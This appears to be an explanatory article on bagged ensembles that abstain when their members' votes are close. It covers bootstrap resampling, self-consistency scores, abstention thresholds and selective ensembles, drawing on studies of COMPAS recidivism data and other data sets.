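# Abstaining when a bagged ensemble disagrees: how abstention rate trades against error

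## Bagging, and classifiers that may decline to answer

A bagged ensemble is a set of predictive models that each train on their own random resample of the same data and then vote on a label. The label with the most votes becomes the prediction. A system can also use how close the vote was to decide whether to predict at all. Declining to predict is called abstention, and research on systems that abstain is known as selective prediction or classification with a reject option. Abstaining on close votes usually lowers the error rate on the remaining cases, but someone else has to handle the unanswered ones.

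Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, give an example of a close vote. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 on people whom American courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They fitted 100 models to random resamples of these data and compared the predictions for two people who were not in the training data. All 100 models predicted that the first person would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second. An agency that had trained a single model would have received a definite answer about both people, with no sign that the answer about the second depended on which resample the model was trained on.

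Cooper and colleagues deliberately chose these two extreme cases by searching the data for the most and the least consistent person they could find. Their appendix describes the search with 10 models, five voting each way, whereas the main text mentions 100. The two cases therefore don't show how many people are near either extreme.

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list. In the COMPAS data, the description consists of 404 features, and the label is 1 if the person reoffended within two years and 0 otherwise. A training procedure builds the classifier from the training set. The researcher keeps the test set, between 20% and 30% of the data in these experiments, out of training. The error rate is the share of test cases for which the predicted label differs from the recorded one. Recorded labels can be wrong. Someone who commits a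 new offence and escapes notice has the label 0, so a model that predicts 1 for that person is counted as making an error. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "observed labels" instead of the more usual "ground truth".

The 100 models were logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The classifier predicts 1 if the probability reaches a cut-off, here 0.5. When a person's probability is near the cut-off, a small change in the weights can flip the predicted label.

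### Resampling and voting

To measure directly how much a prediction depends on the training data, researchers would need to collect many training sets from the same population and train a model on each, but they rarely have more than one set. The bootstrap, introduced by the statistician Bradley Efron in 1979, approximates this by drawing new samples from the existing one. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) used the bootstrap to make predictions and named the method "bootstrap aggregating", or bagging.

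1. Take a training set of n examples. Draw one at random, copy it into a new set and put it back. Do this n times. The new set, a bootstrap sample, is as large as the original, but some examples appear in it several times and others not at all.
2. Run the training procedure on the bootstrap sample. The resulting model is one member of the ensemble.
3. Repeat both steps until there are B members. Breiman used 50 for classification, and Cooper and colleagues typically use 101.
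4. Give each new case to every member and count the labels. The counts form the vote split, for example 87 to 14, and the ensemble predicts the label with more votes.

How many examples does a bootstrap sample miss? A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, and the sample contains the example at least once with probability

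1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

A bootstrap sample of size n, drawn from n training examples, contains on average 65.1% of the distinct examples when n = 10 and 63.4% when n = 100. As n grows, this share approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, so each member trains without roughly 37% of the examples. One of Breiman's early readers thought this seriously wasted data, so Breiman tried bootstrap samples twice as large, which miss only about 14% of the examples, but accuracy did not improve.

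In a bagged ensemble of 101 members, about 37 will not have trained on a given training example, so it can serve as a test case for them. Their votes on it are its out-of-bag votes. Comparing the out-of-bag majority with the recorded label for each example gives an estimate of the ensemble's error rate without a separate test set. A random forest is a bagged ensemble of decision trees in which each split may use only a random selection of the features. Breiman, in *Random Forests*, used out-of-bag estimates to decide how many features to consider at each split. These estimates can be too high when the sample is small and there are many features. Using the votes of all 101 members on a training example would be much worse, because about 64 of them trained on it. A flexible model tends to reproduce the labels it trained on, so the members would appear to agree far more than they would on a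 new case.

### Why voting helps some models more than others

Breiman explains the gain with a small calculation. Suppose that 90% of cases with a certain description have label 1, and that a model trained on a random training set predicts label 1 for this description 60% of the time. A single model is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A large ensemble of such models almost always returns label 1, because 60% is a majority, so it is right with probability 0.90.

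Bagging can also make a poor classifier worse, because it amplifies the majority prediction even when that prediction is usually wrong. If only 40% of the models had predicted label 1, a single model would have been right with probability 0.42, while the vote would have chosen label 0 and been right with probability 0.10.

All of this requires the members to differ. If every bootstrap sample led to the same model, the vote would be unanimous and the ensemble would predict what one model predicts. The gain from bagging therefore depends on how unstable the training procedure is, meaning how much the model changes when the training data change a little.

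Decision trees are the standard example of instability. A tree sorts cases by a sequence of tests on their features, and a deep tree keeps splitting until only a few training examples remain at the end of each branch. Replacing a handful of examples can change an early test, and every test below it then changes too. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns the label of the most similar training example, is much more stable. Bagging can flip its prediction only if that example is missing from at least half of the bootstrap samples. Each sample omits it with a probability of about 37%, so this almost never happens when the ensemble has many members.

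Breiman's experiments fit this account. On eleven data sets, bagging cut the error rate of classification trees by 6% to 77%. On the six data sets where he bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers, the error rates with and without bagging were identical to the last reported digit.

Logistic regression is nearer the stable end, since every training example affects the same set of weights and no single one has much influence. Breiman did not bag it, but he did bag a close relative, linear regression, in simulations. With all the variables included, linear regression was fairly stable and bagging made it slightly less accurate. When a selection procedure first picked a few of the variables, the outcome depended heavily on the sample, and bagging could help a good deal. Cooper and colleagues report that on the COMPAS data, random forests label about 95% of their own training examples correctly and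 logistic regressions only a little over 70%, although in most tasks the two are about equally accurate on new cases. The closer fit makes the forests more sensitive to the particular sample they train on. Logistic regression is only relatively stable, though, since the models that split evenly over the second COMPAS person were logistic regressions.

Breiman also tested ensembles of different sizes on a simulated data set with three classes of waveform. A single tree had an error rate of 29.1%, compared with 21.8% for 10 bagged trees, 19.4% for 25, and 19.3% for both 50 and 100. A few dozen members were therefore enough for an accurate majority vote, but measuring how close the vote is takes more. If the models a procedure can produce are evenly divided between two labels on a case, the share of votes for one label will typically differ from one half by about 10 percentage points in an ensemble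 of 25, and by about 5 in an ensemble of 101.

### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians divide a classifier's error into three sources, and bagging acts mainly on one of them.

Noise is error that no classifier could avoid with the available features. For example, if two defendants have identical records but only one reoffends, any rule based only on those records must be wrong about one of them.

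Bias is error that comes from the kind of model and persists whichever sample it trains on. If the risk of reoffending is high for the young and the old but low in between, a model that can only let risk rise or fall steadily with age will misjudge some group every time. (This is bias in the statistical sense and has nothing to do with prejudice.)

Variance is error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set. For instance, a model trained on one resample predicts that the second COMPAS person will reoffend, while a model trained on another predicts that they will not.

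Breiman knew how the waveform data were simulated, so the error due to noise can be separated from the error due to bias and variance. Noise alone would give even the best possible classifier an error rate of 14%. A single tree had an error rate of 29.1%, and bias and variance together account for the difference of about 15 points. Bagging removed nearly 10 of those points. With real data, nobody knows the lowest possible error rate, so researchers usually cannot measure noise or bias directly.

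Bagged ensembles can estimate variance, since it shows up as disagreement among their members. Cooper and colleagues wanted differences between their models to come only from the resampled data, so they fixed the other choices that can make two training runs differ, such as the settings of the training procedure, and avoided optimisation methods that rely on chance. They measure agreement by self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same learning process, trained on different samples, give a case the same label. Noise and bias may not cause disagreement, since a hundred models can share the same bias and agree on the wrong answer.

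### The option to abstain

Bagging reduces variance on average over many cases, but it cannot settle a case on which the members are evenly divided. Cooper and colleagues imagine 101 members that split 51 to 50. Ordinary bagging returns the label with 51 votes, in the same form as after a unanimous vote, although two more members might have reversed the result. A system that may abstain can decline to label the case.

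Classifiers that may decline to answer are older than bagging. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, traces them to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine could reject a smudged letter and leave it for a person to read instead of guessing. Chow assigned each rejection a penalty smaller than the penalty for a mistake, and returned in 1970 to the tradeoff between errors and rejections. This approach does not require an ensemble. Rabanser describes a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier combined with a selection function that decides whether to release each prediction. The selection function can use any signal of uncertainty, and in a bagged ensemble the natural signal is the vote split.

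Four quantities describe what such a system does. In an invented example, an ensemble receives 1,000 cases, abstains on 200 and predicts the other 800, getting 40 of those predictions wrong.

- The abstention rate is the share of all cases on which the ensemble abstains: 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.
- Coverage is the share it does predict, which is one minus the abstention rate: 80%.
- Selective error is the error rate on the predicted cases alone: 40 out of 800, or 5%.
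- Abstained-set error is the error rate the ensemble would have had on the cases it left out. If its majority votes were wrong on 70 of the 200, this is 35%.

Without the option to abstain, the same ensemble would have made 110 mistakes in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 11%. Each of the 800 released predictions is the one that ordinary bagging would have made, so the fall from 11% to 5% comes entirely from leaving out cases on which the ensemble did badly. A selective error is therefore of little use without its abstention rate, because a system can reach an error of zero by answering only its easiest case.

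The 200 abstentions still have to be dealt with. Deferring a case means passing it to another decision process, called the downstream process. Rabanser lists a human expert, a more powerful model and the collection of more data as possibilities. For example, a radiologist looks again at a scan that the software could not classify, or a loan officer takes over a borderline application. A system can abstain without anyone having arranged for the case to be deferred. If the ensemble abstains on the second COMPAS person, a judge still has to decide what happens to them without a prediction.

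## Scoring agreement and abstaining below a threshold

A system that abstains on close votes needs a score for how much its members agree and a threshold below which it gives no prediction. Cooper and colleagues use a score called self-consistency, which they estimate by counting the pairs of members that agree. They took the name from logic and law, where beliefs or judgments should not contradict one another.

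### From variance to self-consistency

They derive the score from a definition of variance. For each ordered pair of different ensemble members, they treat the first member's vote as if it were the correct label and penalize the second if its vote differs. The penalty is C01 for a false positive (voting 1 where the label is 0) and C10 for a false negative (voting 0 where the label is 1). The variance for a case is the average penalty over all these pairs.

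Suppose that B0 members vote 0 and B1 members vote 1, so that B0 + B1 = B. There are B(B − 1) ordered pairs. Two members with the same vote cost nothing. In B0·B1 of the pairs, the first member voted 0 and the second voted 1, which costs C01 each time. In another B0·B1 pairs it is the other way round, at a cost of C10. The average is therefore

variance = (C01 + C10) · B0 · B1 / (B(B − 1)).

If both mistakes cost 1, this becomes 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)), which is simply the share of pairs that disagree. All other pairs agree, so the self-consistency is

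SC = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)).

A unanimous vote scores 1, since either B0 or B1 is zero. An even split scores about 0.5. If a share p of all the models the learning process could produce would vote 1, two of them chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than 0.5. The estimate from a finite ensemble can fall slightly lower, because the formula never pairs a member with itself. With 100 members split 50 to 50, each agrees with 49 of the other 99, so SC = 49/99, or about 0.495.

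Self-consistency omits the costs because only the ratio between them affects what a classifier should predict, while variance also depends on their size. Costs of 1 and 3 lead to the same decisions as costs of 0.5 and 1.5, but they double the variance. For the same vote of 51 to 50, the variance is about 1.01 with the first pair of costs and 0.50 with the second. Self-consistency depends only on the votes, so it always lies on the same scale.

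The costs still influence the votes themselves. Suppose a member estimates that a defendant will reoffend with probability p. Predicting 1 is a mistake if the person does not reoffend, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C01. The expected cost of predicting 0 is p·C10. Predicting 1 is cheaper when p exceeds

τ = C01 / (C01 + C10),

and τ is the member's cut-off. Equal costs put it at 0.5. If missing a reoffender is three times as bad as a false alarm, it drops to 0.25.

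If the members' estimates for a hypothetical defendant range from 0.4 to 0.6, with half on each side of 0.5, the vote splits evenly at a cut-off of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.25, every member votes 1 and the self-consistency is 1. For another defendant, with estimates between 0.15 and 0.35, the same change in cut-off turns a unanimous 0 into a split vote. Whoever sets the costs therefore also influences which people's predictions look arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 in all their experiments, so their agreement figures apply to that cut-off.

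Much of the earlier work on variance and fairness used Pedro Domingos's 2000 definition of variance. It compares each model with a "main prediction", the label with the lowest average cost when measured against all the models' votes. With equal costs this is the majority vote, but with unequal costs it can be the minority's label. Suppose 60 members vote 1 and 41 vote 0, a false positive costs 3 and a false negative costs 1. Choosing 1 costs 41 × 3 = 123 and choosing 0 costs 60, so the main prediction is 0. Cooper and colleagues compare members in pairs, which requires no main prediction but gives up Domingos's formula for splitting error into noise, bias and variance. They say they did not need the formula.

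### How many votes a threshold requires

An ensemble of 101 members can produce only 51 different scores, from 0.495 for a vote of 51 to 50 up to 1 for a unanimous vote. A vote of 86 to 15 scores 0.745 and a vote of 87 to 14 scores 0.759. Cooper and colleagues use a threshold of κ = 0.75 for illustration, which falls between these two scores, so the ensemble abstains unless at least 87 members agree. Any other threshold between those scores would produce the same abstentions.

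| Threshold κ | Votes required out of 101 | Closest vote that passes | Its self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 56 | 56 to 45 | 0.501 |
| 0.60 | 74 | 74 to 27 | 0.604 |
| 0.70 | 83 | 83 to 18 | 0.704 |
| 0.75 | 87 | 87 to 14 | 0.759 |
| 0.80 | 90 | 90 to 11 | 0.804 |
| 0.90 | 96 | 96 to 5 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 99 | 99 to 2 | 0.961 |
| 1.00 | 101 | 101 to 0 | 1.000 |

A threshold of κ = 0.75 is stricter than requiring three quarters of the votes, which would be 76. A vote of 76 to 25 scores only 0.624. Even κ = 0.5, the lowest threshold in the algorithm, is stricter than majority rule, since the ensemble abstains when the leading label has between 51 and 55 votes.

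Self-consistency also rises unevenly with the size of the majority. Going from 51 votes to 61 raises it by only 0.02, while going from 91 to 101 raises it by 0.18. Very different majorities therefore get similar scores at the bottom of the scale.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on bootstrap samples of the COMPAS data, counting each forest as one member even though it is itself a bagged ensemble of trees. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that the leading label had at most 82 of the 101 votes. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, and Cooper and colleagues call the predictions for these people essentially arbitrary. That description fits a vote of 51 to 50, but a vote of 60 to 41 also scores 0.51, and there a randomly chosen member would return the majority's label 59% of the time. The overall distribution of self-consistency hardly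 changed across ten different divisions of the data into training and test sets.

Agreement was much higher on some other data sets. On Old Adult, 30,162 American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the same procedure gave most cases a score above 0.9. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found high agreement even on reoffending. They studied people released from prisons in Catalonia, which have used the RisCanvi risk assessment tool since 2009, and built 78 alternative models. Two randomly chosen models gave a randomly chosen person the same label 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people.

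Singh and Castillo's models, however, were scoring systems with whole-number weights, not models trained on bootstrap samples. They selected models that were almost equally accurate on the same training data and had similarly small differences in error rates between demographic groups, and they ruled out any in which an adverse factor could lower the risk score. They suggest that these requirements may partly explain the agreement. Their version of self-consistency uses the same count of pairs for any finite set of models, but its meaning depends on how the set was produced. It describes how much a prediction depends on the training sample for a bagged ensemble, and on which acceptable model the prison service adopts for the Catalan models.

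Singh and Castillo also proved how low the average self-consistency can be, given how often the models are wrong. If r out of K models are wrong about a case, then r(K − r) pairs disagree on it. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a case, and δ the fractional part of μ. The average self-consistency is then at least

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / (K(K − 1)/2).

It reaches this minimum when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. If each of 78 models is wrong about 35% of people, roughly the test error of the scoring systems Singh and Castillo started their search from, the minimum is 0.54. The 0.91 they observed is much higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

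### Sampling error near the threshold

The vote split depends on which 101 bootstrap samples the researcher draws. If 85.4% of the models trained on all possible bootstrap samples would vote 1 on some case, its self-consistency would be almost exactly 0.75. In an ensemble of 101, that case would get 86.2 votes for label 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. It would reach the 87 votes required for a prediction a little less than half the time.

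Cases further from the threshold can also end up on the wrong side. If 80% of all possible models would vote 1, the self-consistency is 0.68 and the system should abstain, but about 7% of ensembles will give the case 87 or more votes. If 90% would vote 1, the self-consistency is 0.82, and about 8% of ensembles will abstain anyway. With only 10 members, where κ = 0.75 requires nine votes, these error rates rise to 38% and 26%.

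*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) describes the same problem for the predicted label itself. Two small ensembles from the same training procedure can label a case near the decision boundary differently, and cost, response time and licensing often keep ensembles small in practice.

When Cooper and colleagues trained more than 101 members, the distribution of self-consistency over the test set looked much the same. This suggests that 101 members are enough to estimate the overall share of abstentions, because cases that score too high roughly offset cases that score too low. But an error in one person's score may still put their case on the wrong side of the threshold if it is close.

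Adding members also cannot remove the error that comes from resampling one training set instead of drawing fresh ones. A very large ensemble precisely measures how models trained on resamples of that set vote, but models trained on fresh sets may vote differently.

### Vote share, entropy and more than two labels

With two labels, self-consistency rises with the majority's share of the vote, so any threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. A threshold on vote entropy also corresponds to one on self-consistency. Vote entropy measures how spread out the votes are, from 0 bits for a unanimous vote to 1 bit for an even split. A vote of 87 to 14 has an entropy of 0.58 bits, and a system that abstains above this value abstains on the same inputs as a system with κ = 0.75.

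With more labels, the three measures can rank cases differently. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, needed a measure for medical images, where a blood cell, for example, can belong to one of eight types. They count pairs in the same way. If n_c of M models choose label c, the pairwise agreement is

Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1)),

with the sum running over all labels. For two labels, this equals the formula for self-consistency. The following invented votes show how 100 members might divide over four labels.

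| Votes for the four labels | Leading label's share | Pairwise agreement | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.70 | 0.515 | 1.36 |
| 60, 20, 20, 0 | 0.60 | 0.434 | 1.37 |
| 55, 45, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.99 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 1.00 |

The first case is the clearest by vote share or pairwise agreement, but the third is the clearest by entropy because only two labels have any support. The second case ranks above the third and fourth by vote share but last by pairwise agreement. Which cases the system abstains on therefore depends on the measure.

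The lowest possible agreement also depends on the number of labels. With 50 models it is 0.49 for two labels but only 0.11 for eight. Lockfisch and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the minimum and dividing by one minus the minimum, so the adjusted score always runs from 0 to 1. An agreement of 0.75 becomes 0.51 with two labels and 0.72 with eight, so an uncorrected threshold sets a quite different standard when it is carried over from a two-label task to an eight-label one.

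Lockfisch and colleagues used neural networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, and trained all of them on the full data. They avoided bootstrapping because it takes a lot of computation for such networks, citing a recommendation of at least 200 models, and because neural networks in earlier experiments had done better when trained on the full data. They also worried about rare diseases, which have few examples to spare. Their scores therefore measure how much a diagnosis depends on the random seed, but not how much it depends on which patients were in the training set. The share of images on which the 50 models were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound scans.

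To decide when to abstain, they required a unanimous vote among two, five or ten models (κ = 1). This rule gets much stricter as the number of models grows. If 85% of all possible models would choose the same one of two labels, five models are unanimous 44% of the time and ten are unanimous 20% of the time. An ensemble of 101 would almost never be unanimous.

### Averaged probabilities and calibration

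Counting votes discards how far each member's estimate was from the cut-off, which Banerjee and colleagues consider a weakness of such measures. If 101 members all estimate a probability between 0.51 and 0.55, the vote is unanimous and the self-consistency is 1, although every estimate is close to one half. Averaging the estimates can also give a different label than voting. If 60 members estimate 0.52 and the other 41 estimate 0.10, label 1 wins the vote, but the average probability is 0.35, so averaging would predict 0.

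Many systems decide whether to abstain directly from their predicted probabilities. Banerjee and colleagues list the highest probability, the gap between the two most probable labels and the entropy of the probabilities as common measures. Their own measure combines the ensemble's distance from the cut-off with how much each member's output changes in response to small perturbations of the input.

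In practice, votes and probabilities often single out the same cases. Singh and Castillo found that disagreement was concentrated among people whose scores were, on average, close to the models' cut-offs. Cooper and colleagues also tried averaging the members' probabilities before applying the cut-off, and saw no major differences in their results. The two measures can still differ, as in the unanimous vote with estimates just above 0.5, but that would require models that barely change from one sample to the next. This is more plausible for a simple model with a lot of data than for a deep decision tree.

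A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the people to whom it assigns a probability of 0.7 have label 1. Checking calibration requires observed labels, but self-consistency can be computed without them, which is useful when the outcome won't be known for two years.

Models can be calibrated and self-consistent but still uninformative and often wrong. Suppose 55% of a population has label 1, and a learning process produces models that assign everyone a probability of about 0.55. These models are calibrated and agree on every case, but they are wrong about 45% of people. Two calibrated models may also rely on different features and place the same person on opposite sides of the cut-off.

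### The algorithm step by step

Algorithm 1 of Cooper and colleagues combines bagging with a threshold on self-consistency. It takes a training set, a training procedure, the number of ensemble members B, a threshold κ between 0.5 and 1, and the case to classify.

1. Train B members on bootstrap samples, as in ordinary bagging. Each member may be a single classifier or a bagged ensemble in its own right.
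2. Collect the members' labels for the case in a list.
3. Count the votes for each label and compute the self-consistency.
4. If it is at least κ, return the label with more votes. Otherwise, return "Abstain".

As written, the algorithm trains a new ensemble for each case, but an operator would train the members once and have them vote on every case. The algorithm uses the threshold only in the last step, so the operator can compare any number of thresholds without retraining.

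With κ = 0.75 and 101 members, a vote of 87 to 14 for label 1 returns 1, while votes of 86 to 15 and 51 to 50 both return "Abstain". A human reviewer would learn that the 86 to 15 case nearly passed only if the operator also forwarded the votes. Cooper's doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), reprints the same procedure as Algorithm 2.

### Simple and super ensembling

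Cooper and colleagues run the algorithm in two versions. One version, simple ensembling, combines many models of a type that researchers would normally train singly, for example 101 decision trees. If these models vary a lot from sample to sample, the system abstains often. With random forests on COMPAS and κ = 0.75, it abstained on about 54% of cases.

Super ensembling reduces the variance before it measures agreement. Each of the 101 members is a bag of 51 models. To build one, the researcher draws a bootstrap sample, resamples it 51 times and trains a model on each resample. The bag reports the label that most of its 51 models predict, however narrow the majority. The algorithm then computes self-consistency from the 101 bags' labels and abstains if the result is below κ. This takes 101 × 51 = 5,151 models instead of 101. On COMPAS with random forests, super ensembling lowered the abstention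 rate to about 11%.

Suppose each model votes 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Two models then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An ensemble of 101 such models will typically split about 61 to 40. Simple ensembling needs 87 votes to make a prediction, so it abstains.

A bag of 51 of these models predicts label 1 if at least 26 of them vote for it, which happens with probability 0.926. Two bags therefore agree with probability 0.926² + 0.074², or about 0.86. On average, 94 of 101 bags predict label 1, so super ensembling will almost always predict label 1 too.

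Real models in a bag are not independent, since they all train on resamples of the same bootstrap sample. If that sample contains several unusual cases that favour label 1, most of the 51 models will lean the same way. In the extreme, the first bootstrap sample determines the prediction, and all 51 models in a bag always agree. Then 60% of bags report label 1 and two bags agree with probability 0.52, the same as with simple ensembling. For real ensembles, the probability of agreement on such a case is somewhere between 0.52 and 0.86. The fall from 54% to 11% on COMPAS suggests that the 51 votes often add information, though the bags still disagreed too much on the remaining 11%.

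Resampling twice also changes the individual models, because each one trains on about 47% of the distinct examples in the original training set, compared with 63% for an ordinary bootstrap sample.

Even with the same κ, simple ensembling measures how likely another single model is to give the same label, while super ensembling measures how likely another bag of 51 is to do so. In the invented case, individual models agree only slightly more often than coin tosses would, but the bags agree because they reliably detect a slight lean towards label 1. Larger bags would detect even slighter leans. If each model votes 1 with probability 0.55, two bags of 51 independent models agree with probability 0.64 and the system abstains, whereas two bags of 501 would agree with probability 0.98. Bag size, like κ, therefore affects whether the system abstains.

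Cooper and colleagues expected super ensembling to abstain less because bags can reliably reproduce a slight majority among individual models. They warned that it may also make more mistakes, since that majority can be wrong in cases where individual models hardly agree. They also argue against accepting a narrow majority merely because it can be estimated reliably, since the prediction may remain arbitrary, and this objection applies to large bags too.

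### Whether abstaining makes a system more self-consistent

Abstaining on every case that scores below 0.75 raises the average agreement score of the remaining cases. Cooper and colleagues also give a short proof of the stronger claim that a system with the option to abstain is at least as self-consistent as one without it.

The proof concerns repeated runs of the whole system on a single case. Each run can return 0, 1 or "Abstain". Cooper and colleagues define an abstention as agreeing with both labels, so only pairs with one 0 and one 1 count as disagreements. The formula remains

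SC = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)),

except that B now counts the abstentions as well and can be larger than B0 + B1. Replacing a 0 or a 1 with an abstention never adds a disagreement and may remove some, so self-consistency cannot fall.

The self-consistency score depends on how abstentions are counted. Suppose ten runs return five 0s and five 1s, which gives a self-consistency of 0.44. If two runs on each side abstain instead, three 0s and three 1s remain. The score rises to 0.80 under the definition in the proof, which counts an abstention as agreeing with every answer. It falls to 0.27 if an abstention is a third answer that agrees only with other abstentions, and to 0.40 if only pairs in which both runs made a prediction count. A system that always abstains would have a perfect score under the first two definitions and no score under the third.

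The definition treats an abstention as agreeing with either label, which makes sense if the concern is that a person might receive contradictory predictions. Cooper and colleagues bootstrapped the algorithm's output a third time and report that nearly all cases had a self-consistency of 1. But it may matter a great deal to a defendant whether the software labels them high-risk or leaves the decision to a judge. If one run labels them high-risk and another abstains, the two runs count as agreeing in the proof, even though the defendant's treatment still depends on the resampling.

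Lockfisch and colleagues give no credit when one ensemble predicts and another abstains, because they treat the stability of that prediction as impossible to assess. Under this stricter scoring, requiring unanimity usually increased agreement, but not always. On breast ultrasound scans, agreement fell from 90.0% for single models of one network type to 87.9% for unanimous ensembles of ten.

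## Abstaining when another ensemble might reverse the majority

An ensemble with a threshold of κ = 0.75 abstains on a vote of 61 to 40, even though the same label would probably win if another 101 members were trained in the same way. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2022) bases abstention on whether another ensemble might choose a different label. A selective ensemble predicts only if the leading label is so far ahead of the runner-up that the lead is unlikely to be due to a lucky draw of members.

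The rule aims to return the true majority label, the one that would get the most votes if every model the training procedure could produce voted. Black and colleagues call this label the mode prediction, and it can still be wrong about the case.

The members are neural networks that differ either in the random seed that sets their initial weights or in which single example is left out of their training set. Both disturb training less than bootstrapping does, so the abstention rates below are not comparable with those of the bootstrapped forests on COMPAS. The rule would also work with bootstrap samples, because these are independent draws from one training set. The true majority label would then be the one that most models trained on resamples of that set would choose.

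### Testing the lead

The rule uses a two-sided binomial test, which compares the vote with a series of coin tosses.

1. Count the votes and keep only the two labels with the most. Call their counts n_A and n_B.
2. Suppose that both labels were equally popular among all possible models. Each of the n_A + n_B votes would then be like the toss of a fair coin. Compute the probability p that the tosses would split at least as unevenly as the votes did, in either direction.
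3. If p is at most α, a limit that the operator chooses in advance, return the leading label. Otherwise, abstain.

Black and colleagues mostly use α = 0.05. At this level, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has p = 2/32 = 0.0625, the probability that five fair coin flips all land the same way. Six unanimous members would be enough (p = 0.031).

An ensemble of ten needs a vote of at least 9 to 1 to avoid abstaining (p = 22/1,024, or 0.021). It abstains at 8 to 2 (p = 0.109). With twenty members, 15 to 5 is enough (p = 0.041) but 14 to 6 is not (p = 0.115).

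When there are more than two labels, the test uses only the votes for the top two. If ten members split 8, 1 and 1 over three labels, comparing 8 with 1 gives p = 0.039, so the ensemble predicts. If both dissenters had chosen the same label, the ensemble would have abstained. A large ensemble can even predict a label that lacks a majority. If 1,000 members split 400, 300 and 300, the leading label is significantly ahead although 60% of the members voted for other labels.

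### What the theorem guarantees

Black and colleagues prove that, for any case, a selective ensemble has probability at most α of returning a label other than the true majority label. The probability is over the random draw of members, which must be independent of one another.

For example, suppose that 60% of all possible models would vote 1 on some case. An ensemble of twenty returns label 1 if at least 15 members vote for it, which happens 12.6% of the time. It returns label 0 only 0.16% of the time and abstains in the remaining 87%.

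With two labels, an ensemble can return the wrong one only if the less popular label happens to be significantly ahead. This is most likely when the two are almost equally popular, and even then a lead large enough to pass the test occurs at most a fraction α of the time. About half of these leads belong to the more popular label, so the actual risk with twenty members is about 2%. For more than two labels, the proof relies on a 2019 result by Kenneth Hung and William Fithian about verifying which category in a sample is most common.

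The guarantee covers all draws of the ensemble, including those that abstain. Black and colleagues also describe it as a bound for the points on which the ensemble does not abstain, but that stronger claim is false for very close cases. If 51% of all possible models would vote 1, an ensemble of twenty predicts only about 4% of the time, and roughly 39% of those predictions are label 0. The theorem still holds, because 39% of 4% is less than 5%, but someone who receives a prediction cannot conclude that it matches the true majority with 95% probability.

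Two corollaries follow from the theorem. Let β be an upper bound on the expected abstention rate. Averaged over all cases, the probability that a selective ensemble's output differs from the true majority label is at most α + β, since it must either abstain or return another label. The probability that two selective ensembles have different outputs is at most

2(α + β),

because at least one of them must do one of these two things. With α = 0.05 and an abstention rate of 2.4%, the bound is 14.8%. With an abstention rate of 16.5% it is 43%, which is not much of a guarantee.

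In the second bound, a prediction from one ensemble and an abstention from the other count as a disagreement, whereas in Cooper and colleagues' proof, an abstention counts as agreeing with every label. If only contradictory labels count, β drops out and the bound is 2α, or 10%. With two labels and twenty members, two independent ensembles contradict each other less than 0.1% of the time even on an evenly divided case, because both have to predict and their predictions have to be opposite.

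### Experiments on seven data sets

Black and colleagues tested the rule on five tabular data sets and two image sets. The tabular sets cover credit risk in Germany, credit risk in Taiwan, income in the American census (Adult), seizures in brain recordings, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The image sets contain photographs of clothing and images of colorectal tissue. For each kind of randomness, they trained 500 networks on each tabular set and 200 on each image set. They drew ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 members from these networks, with 24 ensembles of each size for tabular data and 10 for images. They then compared pairs of ensembles on every test case and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

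They did the same with 24 single networks. On German Credit, at least two of the networks disagreed on 57% of the test cases when the networks differed by random seed, and on 26% when they differed by one left-out example. On the other data sets, the figures ranged from 3% to 10%. Two networks chosen at random would disagree much less often, because these figures count a case even if only one of the 24 networks differs from the rest. If 5% of all possible networks would predict differently from the rest on some case, a group of 24 includes at least one of them 71% of the time.

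Selective ensembles of all sizes never contradicted each other on the test cases. Ensembles of five could not have done so, because they always abstain. The result is meaningful for larger ensembles, but it covers only pairs in which both ensembles predict, so one may still have labelled a person a good credit risk while another abstained.

Finding no conflicts is also a better result than the test guarantees. When a case divides all possible models evenly, 24 independent ensembles of twenty models would include at least two that contradict each other about 15% of the time. Someone who repeats the experiment on data with many such cases should expect an occasional conflict.

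The following results are for ensembles of twenty members that differ by random seed, tested on the tabular data sets. Ordinary ensembles always return the label with the most votes. The last column is calculated from the accuracies that Black and colleagues report.

| Data set | Cases with conflicting single networks | Cases with conflicting ordinary ensembles | Abstention rate of selective ensembles | Share of abstained cases that the vote would have got right |
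|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 50% |
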